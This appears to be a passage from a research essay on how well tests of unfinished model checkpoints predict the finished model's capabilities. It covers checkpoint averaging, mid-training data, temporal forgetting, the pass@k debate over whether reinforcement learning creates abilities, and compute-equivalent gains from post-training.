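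This makes scores from the middle of a run hard to interpret. The learning rate for Olmo 3 32B followed a cosine curve from its peak towards a tenth of that value, so halfway along the curve it was still about 55% of the peak. A checkpoint saved then had seen about half the data and also had the extra error. Ettinger and colleagues could lower the learning rate to zero before each of their regular tests of the 7B model. This would have taken too much compute for the 32B model, so they instead averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 updates apart.

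Averaging works because a checkpoint's weights are the starting weights plus all the updates so far. In an average of four checkpoints, the updates made before the first one count in full. Those between the first and second count for three quarters, the next for half and the last for a quarter. A falling learning rate shrinks late updates in much the same way. The match is approximate because a model trained at a lower rate would have had different weights when its later updates were computed. *WSM* (2025) works out the relationship for several patterns of decay. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaging gave a fast and reliable estimate, using little compute, of how a model would perform after the learning rate fell. A safety tester could do the same with checkpoints the developer has already saved.

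Some developers also use averaging to build the final base model. Ettinger and colleagues merged two mid-training runs of Olmo 3 32B, and the result scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in mathematics than the separate runs. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a model merged from three mid-trained variants outperformed each of them. Even a test at the end of one run therefore slightly understates what the merged model can do.

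### Data that arrives late

Because the learning rate also falls during mid-training, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes for OLMo 2, a comparison of scores before and after that stage measures both effects together. Ettinger and colleagues made this comparison for their own models and for two other open families, Marin and Apertus:

| Model | Mathematics, before → after | Code, before → after | Multiple-choice science, before → after |
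|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 12.7 → 41.7 | 7.1 → 10.4 | 61.0 → 64.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 23.5 → 59.8 | 19.8 → 31.9 | 64.0 → 67.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 72.3 → 75.6 |
| Marin 8B | 11.2 → 40.5 | 8.0 → 20.8 | 60.9 → 68.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 19.2 → 29.3 | 9.9 → 19.0 | 61.1 → 66.7 |

Olmo 3 7B gained 36 points in mathematics but only 3 in multiple-choice science from 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of all the tokens it had seen by then. *ArchSpace* (2026) likewise found that scores rose in all four of its groups of tests, for models based on two different designs, although it also allowed the models longer inputs after mid-training.

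Trial runs for Olmo 3 help to separate the two effects. Ettinger and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 100 billion tokens of web text, questions and instructions, with no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. They trained another on the same number of tokens, with a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning but no question-and-answer or instruction data. The first copy scored 27.5 in mathematics and 11.9 in code, and the second scored 60.8 and 35.6. The learning rate fell in both runs, so it can't explain the 33-point difference in mathematics, and the choice of data must account for most of it. The second copy did worse on general knowledge, scoring 69.6 on non-science multiple choice compared with the first copy's 78.1.

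Part of the mathematics gain came from training on the test task. For one dataset, the team generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training examples in a benchmark called MATH. In a small trial, this dataset raised the MATH score by 13 points. The gain in general mathematical ability was therefore probably smaller than the gain shown in the table.

These results imply that an early test will understate the finished model's abilities most in the subjects that the developer saves for late training. For example, a pre-training test of biology or computer security skills will understate them by more if the company holds back its best material on those subjects until mid-training.

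### When an earlier checkpoint does better

Later training can lower some scores. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the length of text that Olmo 3 could take in, the 7B model's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4, and the 32B model's fell from 69.7 to 61.4.

A model can start getting some questions wrong that it used to get right, even as its overall score rises. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this temporal forgetting in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They compared 13 published reasoning models with the models their developers had started from. On average, 9.5% of the questions were ones that the starting model got right and the later model got wrong. OpenR1-7B, for example, improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems, but 9.2% of the problems were ones that only its starting model got right.

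The researchers then trained three models themselves, by fine-tuning on examples or by reinforcement learning, and saved eight checkpoints from each run. The temporal forgetting score is the share of questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly minus the share that the final checkpoint answered correctly. After reinforcement learning, the final version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 39.7% of the olympiad problems, but the checkpoints together solved 58.7%, for a score of 19 points. Across all the runs and three main benchmarks, scores ranged from 6.4 to 56.1 points.

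Luck inflates these figures because they compare eight attempts with one. The highest figure came from GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Eight independent random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time, so a high figure there is weak evidence that a model forgot anything. Guessing helps much less on TheoremQA, where the model must write its own answer, and the figure there was still about 20 points.

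In a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over eight checkpoints. Spreading the answers solved 19 percentage points more of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 13 points more in another competition set and 4 points more in AIME 2025. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 19 points is about six problems. But spreading the answers did better on all three sets, and extra attempts can't explain the gain because both methods had 64. On one AIME problem, the success rate ranged from 6% to 34% across checkpoints.

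A checkpoint can therefore score higher than the finished model on some questions. If any checkpoint completes a dangerous task, the developer should keep that result on record even if the finished model fails the same task. The finished model may still succeed with more attempts, and anyone who stole the checkpoint would have a model that can complete the task.

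## Whether reasoning training reveals abilities or creates them

Reinforcement learning can add many points to a checkpoint's score, and researchers disagree about why. Some think that a base model can already reason its way to the right answers but rarely does, and that training makes it do so reliably. Others think training teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

If training only makes existing abilities reliable, a careful enough test of the checkpoint can find them, and most of the shortfall is an elicitation gap. The developer has to forecast any new abilities that training adds, or leave a margin for them, because no test of the checkpoint will find them. The dispute mostly concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code.

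### Counting success over many attempts

Both sides rely on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A test's pass@k score is the average over its problems, so it can distinguish models that have the same pass@1 score. Suppose one model solves every problem 2% of the time, and another always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 2% at pass@1, but at pass@256 the first scores 99.4% and the second still scores 2%. Training that only improved reliability would greatly raise the first model's pass@1 score but wouldn't change the second's.

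Testers do not know p, and putting a rough estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. They instead make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts, and 56 of these include no correct attempt. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

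If training only makes existing abilities reliable, the finished model should solve only problems that the checkpoint already solves at least occasionally. The checkpoint's pass@256 would then be a rough ceiling on the finished model's pass@1, and a tester could measure it without training the model further.

Lucky guesses can make this ceiling far too high, even on tests that aren't multiple-choice. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Programming problems are less affected, because a program rarely passes a set of tests by luck.

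The measure also requires a way to check each answer. If a model proposes 256 laboratory protocols, finding out whether any of them works is expensive. For an open-ended task, such as planning an attack, experts may not even agree on what counts as success.

On long tasks, where small errors compound, repeated sampling can give far too low a ceiling for what training could achieve. A checkpoint that is 50% reliable per step completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Training that only made each step more reliable could still enable the model to complete the whole task.

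### Evidence that training reveals abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models of up to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, code and problems with images, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

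The researchers also trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from the collection and on MATH500, an easier set:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
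| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The base model's pass@256 of 69.1% was a valid but loose upper limit here on the finished model's score, which was 28.3%. The decline in pass@256 was small at first. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the same problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's result. The evidence that training failed to expand the set of problems the model could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that training shrank it.

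Results on individual problems support the same conclusion. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. On the hardest AIME problems, it had reasoned soundly at least once in five of the six clear cases.

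*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly after it. When the model had 64 attempts at each problem before this training, it solved all 29. Its average success rate was 23.5% per attempt, so a few attempts at each problem would have revealed most of the gain.

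Yue and colleagues found that one kind of post-training, distillation, did raise pass@k for every k they tried. Distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. If a developer plans to distil a stronger model into the checkpoint, the checkpoint's pass@256 is not a safe upper limit on what the finished model can do.

### Recovering the gain without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning from a base model by changing only how it picks answers. A model gives each complete answer a probability p. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw answers in proportion to p⁴, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

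Nobody can compute p⁴ for every possible answer, so the method approximates it by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random point in the answer so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software keeps or discards the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions, without using the correct answer. After ten such revisions, the model writes the next block.

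A simpler way to favour probable text is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. This shifts each choice towards the most likely next token, regardless of what can follow it. Suppose a model begins 40% of its answers with A and always finishes them the same way. It begins the other 60% with B and then splits evenly among three endings, so each complete B answer has a probability of 20%. A low temperature favours B because it is the more likely first token, whereas power sampling favours A because it leads to the most likely complete answer.

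On MATH500, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 78.5%. Power sampling recovered 87% of that gain but used nearly nine times as many tokens per answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. Unlike pass@k, power sampling doesn't need a checker to choose among the attempts, so a safety tester could also use it to improve a checkpoint's answers on open-ended tasks.

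Power sampling has worked much less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning raised its score from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6%, about the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, close to the 13.3% from always picking the most likely token. Even on MATH500, it raised the score only from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. The gains may have been small partly because ordinary sampling in this study already used a fairly low temperature, and lowering the temperature alone had produced most of Karan and Du's gain.

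The same study also ran the trained model alongside the base model while the base model wrote each answer. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the software used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the AIME score to 18.4%, recovering 90% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

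The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning if something steered it at a few points. But the steering came from the trained model, which a tester does not have during pre-training. So a checkpoint can have an ability, in this sense, that testers cannot bring out.

### Evidence that training creates abilities

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to what a model can already do, because the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in the group fails. If a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 3% chance of including a success, while a group of 512 has a 64% chance. Progress on easier problems can also raise the success rate on harder ones until the model begins to solve some of those too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can use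 this effect to take a model beyond its starting abilities.

Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps. ProRL, a 2025 method from NVIDIA, trains for thousands of steps. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL lastingly expanded what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaued on others.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared a ProRL model with its starting model on graph colouring, in which the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On the standard puzzles, the starting model solved 14% at the first attempt and the ProRL model solved all of them. The starting model also solved all of them when it had 64 attempts, so training had made an existing ability reliable. On puzzles whose networks had 20 points, however, the starting model scored 0% with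 one or two attempts, while the ProRL model scored 88% with one and 98% with two. *The Invisible Leash* counts this second result as a real expansion of what the model can solve.

Longer training eventually stops helping. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had already had 3,000 steps of training. With the original 16 attempts per problem, another 535 steps raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 attempts per problem, 191 steps raised it to 63.0 and its coding score from 52.0 to 54.2. These are small gains in pass@1, so they could come from greater reliability as easily as from new abilities.

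A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@256 stays flat. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total did not rise. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems at risk of becoming unsolvable are those that a model solves only by repeated sampling. This matters for safety because a developer needs to know whether the model can do a particular dangerous task, and that task could be among the new successes even if the total is stable.

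### What the base model must already have

The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what their pre-training data taught them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models, with 100 million weights, entirely on artificial arithmetic word problems. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty and measured pass@128, counting an answer as correct only if every step was right.

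On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points. Training worked best on problems slightly beyond the pre-training range, with 11 to 14 operations. Training on these also improved pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Using the base model's pass@128 as a ceiling would therefore have underestimated what the trained model could do on those problems.

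The model still needed the basic skills first. Another experiment changed the setting of the word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning did not help the model solve problems in the new setting if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations if simple two-operation examples in that setting made up 1%. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that short post-training does not add missing retrieval and reasoning skills, and that fine-tuning adds them only if it lasts about as long as pre-training.

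These results suggest that reinforcement learning can create an ability by combining skills but rarely supplies the skills. If this also holds for large models, a tester can learn more from testing the parts of a dangerous task separately than from repeating the whole task 256 times. A checkpoint that can do every part may learn to combine them, while one that can't will probably need more pre-training or mid-training first.

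Mid-training can supply such parts, though ordinary scores do not always show that it has. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of similar size the same reinforcement learning in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved substantially. Llama-3.2-3B barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. It often stated an answer immediately, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

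The researchers then gave the Llama model more mid-training on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. The last two scored similarly before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint scored higher afterwards. Similarly, two collections of mathematical web pages improved the base model by nearly the same amount, but after reinforcement learning one produced large gains and the other only marginal ones. A Llama model given longer mid-training, on about 220 billion tokens, matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning.

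Two checkpoints with equal scores can therefore differ in what they can do after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared the base models on ordinary benchmark scores, but testing them with many attempts per problem might have revealed a difference. A developer that changes its mid-training data should not assume that reinforcement learning will add as much as it did to the previous model.

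### Agent tasks

Yue and colleagues left open whether their findings would apply to agents. An agent may need the result of one search to know what to search for next, so extra attempts cannot make up for a limit of one search per attempt. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

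The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 200 questions that required a search tool. They then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions in which the second search depended on the first, the number solved at least once rose from 77 before this training to 81 after it. The model solved five questions it had not solved before and failed one it had. The gains and losses were the same on 100 questions that needed two independent searches. On 100 mathematics problems, which it had not trained on, the model gained three and lost three.

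Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities, but the evidence is weak. The mathematics result shows that several questions can switch between solved and unsolved without any overall improvement. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" questions before training.

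Yue and colleagues' measurements have held up for short training runs on mathematics and code, where most of the gain is in reliability. Their broader claim, that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, has not held up for longer training or for problems just beyond the pre-training range, and it is still unsettled for agent tasks. Karan and Du nearly matched reinforcement learning, but that result has not extended to AIME. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about how often frontier training creates new abilities. A pass@256 near zero on a short question with a checkable answer is still fairly good evidence that modest reinforcement learning will not produce the ability. It is weak evidence for a long agent task, where the tester should also measure how reliably the checkpoint completes each step.

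## Measuring how much post-training adds

A developer with an early test result needs to know how much post-training will raise the score. Percentage-point gains are hard to compare across benchmarks, so researchers often convert them into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a post-training method is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the method.

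### Reading the gain off a curve

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to score p*.
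4. Divide C′ by C.

The models should be compute-optimal, meaning their developer chose the model size and amount of data that give the best result for the compute.

Suppose a developer has trained four models and tested them without post-training:

| Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 10% |
| 10²⁴ | 20% |
| 10²⁵ | 30% |
| 10²⁶ | 40% |

The developer then post-trains the 10²⁴ model, and its score rises from 20% to 27%. Without post-training, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so a score of 27% would take 10^0.7, or about 5, times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 5. Whenever the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute,

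compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

where g is the number of points gained and s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. On a test where s is 30 instead of 10, the same 7 points would be worth a factor of only 1.7, and it would take 21 points to make a factor of 5.

Expressing the gain from post-training as a multiple of effective compute lets a developer compare it with a safety buffer, the distance between the test result at which the developer starts to act and the capability threshold. If the buffer allows for a sixfold rise in effective compute and post-training is worth a factor of 10, the buffer is too small. A gain of seven benchmark points can't be compared with the buffer unless the developer knows how steeply scores on that test rise with effective compute. Even on a single test, a 25-point gain by a model that started at 5% doesn't help predict the gain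 of a model that starts at 80%.

### Cheap improvements in 2023

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' published results for five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Usually they could calculate only a lower bound on the gain, from a small improved model that beat a larger unimproved one. For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with about 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. The gain on those questions was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

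| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
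| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 in school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science; over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings) | over 3,900 in following instructions; over 130 on some language tests; none on many | 0.31% | unchanged |

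Most of the improvements in the survey helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5, and many helped as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues therefore advised developers to test models with the best improvements available.

InstructGPT is the closest of these to the case of an unfinished model, because it adds instruction tuning, which a base model lacks. Its highest figure is also the least reliable, because it comes from human raters' preferences among answers, which the training optimized.

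### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published a more direct measurement. OpenAI had given it access to the base version of GPT-4 and two released versions, so it could compare models that differed only in post-training. The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions with the help of a browser. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight, and hacking 2%. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had stopped rising.

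The base model, given an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, succeeded on 5% (±2 points) of the tasks with a simple scaffold that ran commands and Python code. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (±6 points) with the same scaffold. METR calculated a gain of 26 points from the unrounded scores.

METR then tried to improve on the June version. It switched to OpenAI's own format for conversations and tool use, and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings, then had the original model propose eight actions at every step and took the one the second model rated highest. The success rate rose to 38%, give or take 6, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so the choice of scaffold can also lower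 a score.

The gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both had METR's best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues cite common estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. Together, these suggest a compute-equivalent gain of very roughly 10. METR suspected that this comparison understates the gain, because it had tuned its methods for GPT-4 and may have gotten less out of GPT-3.5 Turbo than it could have.

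The 26-point figure may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and included some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 agent succeed on part of them. It could also be too low for dangerous tasks, which may be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do. METR says the results allow only "rough predictions".

METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before they test it. This is sensible, but METR didn't try it on the base model in this experiment, so we don't know how much of the 26 points a light fine-tune would have recovered. The smaller gain from METR's added effort also doesn't show how much a tester could improve a checkpoint's performance, because METR was working with a model that OpenAI had already finished.

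### What reasoning training is worth

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, had a kind of reasoning training that GPT-4 lacked in 2023. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, estimated what that training added. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then found how much compute the curve matched to the reasoning model's score. On the science test GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times the compute, with a central value of about 10.

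Outsiders have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was trained from, and the curves are based on few data points. The estimates also combine the effects of training and of thinking for longer. Epoch AI could compare the two effects in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each effect accounts for a factor of about 3.

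The combined figure is the useful one for early testing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with critics of reinforcement learning that much of its benefit comes from letting models use longer outputs productively. A checkpoint without this training lacks both parts of the gain, and a larger token allowance alone may not make up for it.

This factor of 10 also comes on top of instruction tuning, which GPT-4o had already undergone. Multiplying it by the factor of 10 from METR's experiment would put the difference between a base model and a reasoning model at a factor of about 100, but both numbers are rough and come from different tasks.

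More recent reports on open models give gains in points. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's scores by 8 to 13 points for following instructions and by 5 to 6 for complex reasoning, compared with the same models after preference tuning. The coding company Cursor has post-trained the same open base model, Kimi K2.5, more than once. Its *Composer* page lists scores of 61.7% for Composer 2 and 69.3% for Composer 2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line. On Cursor's own test of harder programming tasks, the score rose from 52.2% to 63.2%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex practice tasks and new learning methods.

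Both versions of Composer were finished products built from the same checkpoint, so a developer that changes its post-training plan after a test can make the test result outdated. It's hard to express gains from post-training as an equivalent amount of compute, because that requires scores from a family of models trained with different amounts of compute. This is why Epoch AI could not do it for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok.

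### Limits of the measure

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the task on which it was measured. Toolformer gained nothing in translation, even though it had a translation tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as large in competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found that reasoning training barely improved results on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked. Reasoning models did little better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, possibly because tasks without checkable answers are harder to train on.

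Most tests of dangerous capabilities have no published estimate of how much post-training adds. Eli and Joel tried to forecast these gains for the risk-assessment group SaferAI and concluded that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

It is also unclear whether gains multiply. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT comes from multiplying a factor of 30 for fine-tuning by 130 for reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues suspect that improvements to the same task have diminishing returns, and that the true total is therefore much lower than the product. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for competitive programming, gives some idea of this. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a model with a billion weights. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps slightly lowered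 it. This uncertainty about multiplying gains is a reason to doubt the factor of 100 from base model to reasoning model.

The measure becomes unreliable when extra pre-training barely helps. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 point, a 7-point gain from post-training counts as a 10-million-fold increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues got a factor of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on mathematics problems, and considered some of their estimates implausibly high. If a model without a scaffold can't do a task at any size, C′ does not exist. The researchers gave no figure for most scaffolds, and they considered the measure meaningless for new tasks that only an agent can attempt, which include many of the tasks that worry safety testers.

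A badly trained comparison model causes a milder form of the same problem. The largest model in the study of step-by-step prompting was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is and the prompting look better. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models.

The gain can also change with scale. Step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more than small ones, so a figure from a small model may be too low for a frontier model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly distinguishes improvements to training methods that work equally well at every size from those that depend on compute. When the gain depends on scale, its definition becomes ambiguous, because the extra compute an unimproved model would need to catch up is a different multiple from the compute an improved model could save.

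Researchers may also choose benchmarks on which their method looks good. Given all these sources of error, a developer could reasonably use the measure to tell a factor of 3 from a factor of 100, but shouldn't rely on it to tell a factor of 6 from a factor of 10. A decision about a buffer may depend on that smaller difference.

### Post-training's share of compute

Most of the methods in the 2023 survey used less than 1% of a model's training compute. Reinforcement learning has since made post-training much larger. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, took about 20% as much compute as pre-training its base model. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, almost certainly counting only the reasoning training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*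 reported a tenfold increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI expected that, at this pace, reinforcement learning would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and that its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributed the major gains of the preceding months to increased compute for reinforcement learning.

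Frontier developers disclose little about how much of their compute now goes to post-training, and the best public figures come from smaller companies and open models. Cursor says that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning after Kimi K2.5. Some of that may have been further pre-training on code, which Cursor did for Composer 2. Still, Cursor spent several times as much compute on further training as had gone into Kimi K2.5, and it is in much the same position as anyone else who obtains a strong model's weights.

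How much post-training added to Olmo 3 depends on what one counts. Based on the chip-hours that Morrison and colleagues report, the last stages of post-training made up about 8% of the final training run for the 32B reasoning model, but only 0.6% for the version that answers without long reasoning. If one also counts failed runs and experiments, reinforcement learning took 17% of the project's compute. Post-training took nine days, or 16% of the training time, partly because Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times to find good settings.

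Chip-hours overstate post-training's share of the computation, because chips do less work per hour in reinforcement learning. They spend most of that time generating attempts, which accounted for 87% of the energy in the last stages of post-training for the 32B reasoning model. In a study of research spending, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 15 to 35% of their maximum speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, 8% of the chip-hours would account for about 4% of the operations.

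Post-training that uses a small share of training compute doesn't always produce a small gain. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on benchmarks after reinforcement learning that used less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. It had first learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and that percentage doesn't include the compute used to train o3-mini.

For a developer that trains its own frontier model, though, more reinforcement learning should widen the gap between the checkpoint and the finished model. Suppose the invented model that improved from 20% to 27% used 1% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, and that every tenfold increase in post-training compute adds 5 points. Raising post-training compute to 50% of pre-training compute would then add about 8.5 points, for a score of 35.5%. The compute-equivalent gain would rise from 5 to about 35, so a developer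 that still used the older figure of 5 would understate the effect of post-training by a factor of 7.

How much a given increase in reinforcement learning improves a model is uncertain. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from 100 times more compute per answer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. On the o1 chart, 100 times more training raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord argues that such large increases in training were possible only because developers started from a very low base, and that they will soon be impractical. Epoch AI objects that Ord's estimate rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It adds that better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient, and that OpenAI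 had little reason to economize when this stage was still a small part of the cost. Even at the rate on the o1 chart, a fiftyfold increase in training would add about 28 points on AIME.

When mid-training includes instructions and worked reasoning, as it did for Olmo 3, a checkpoint from the end of that stage may already have some of the gains that used to come from post-training. Testing that checkpoint may therefore understate the finished model's abilities by less.

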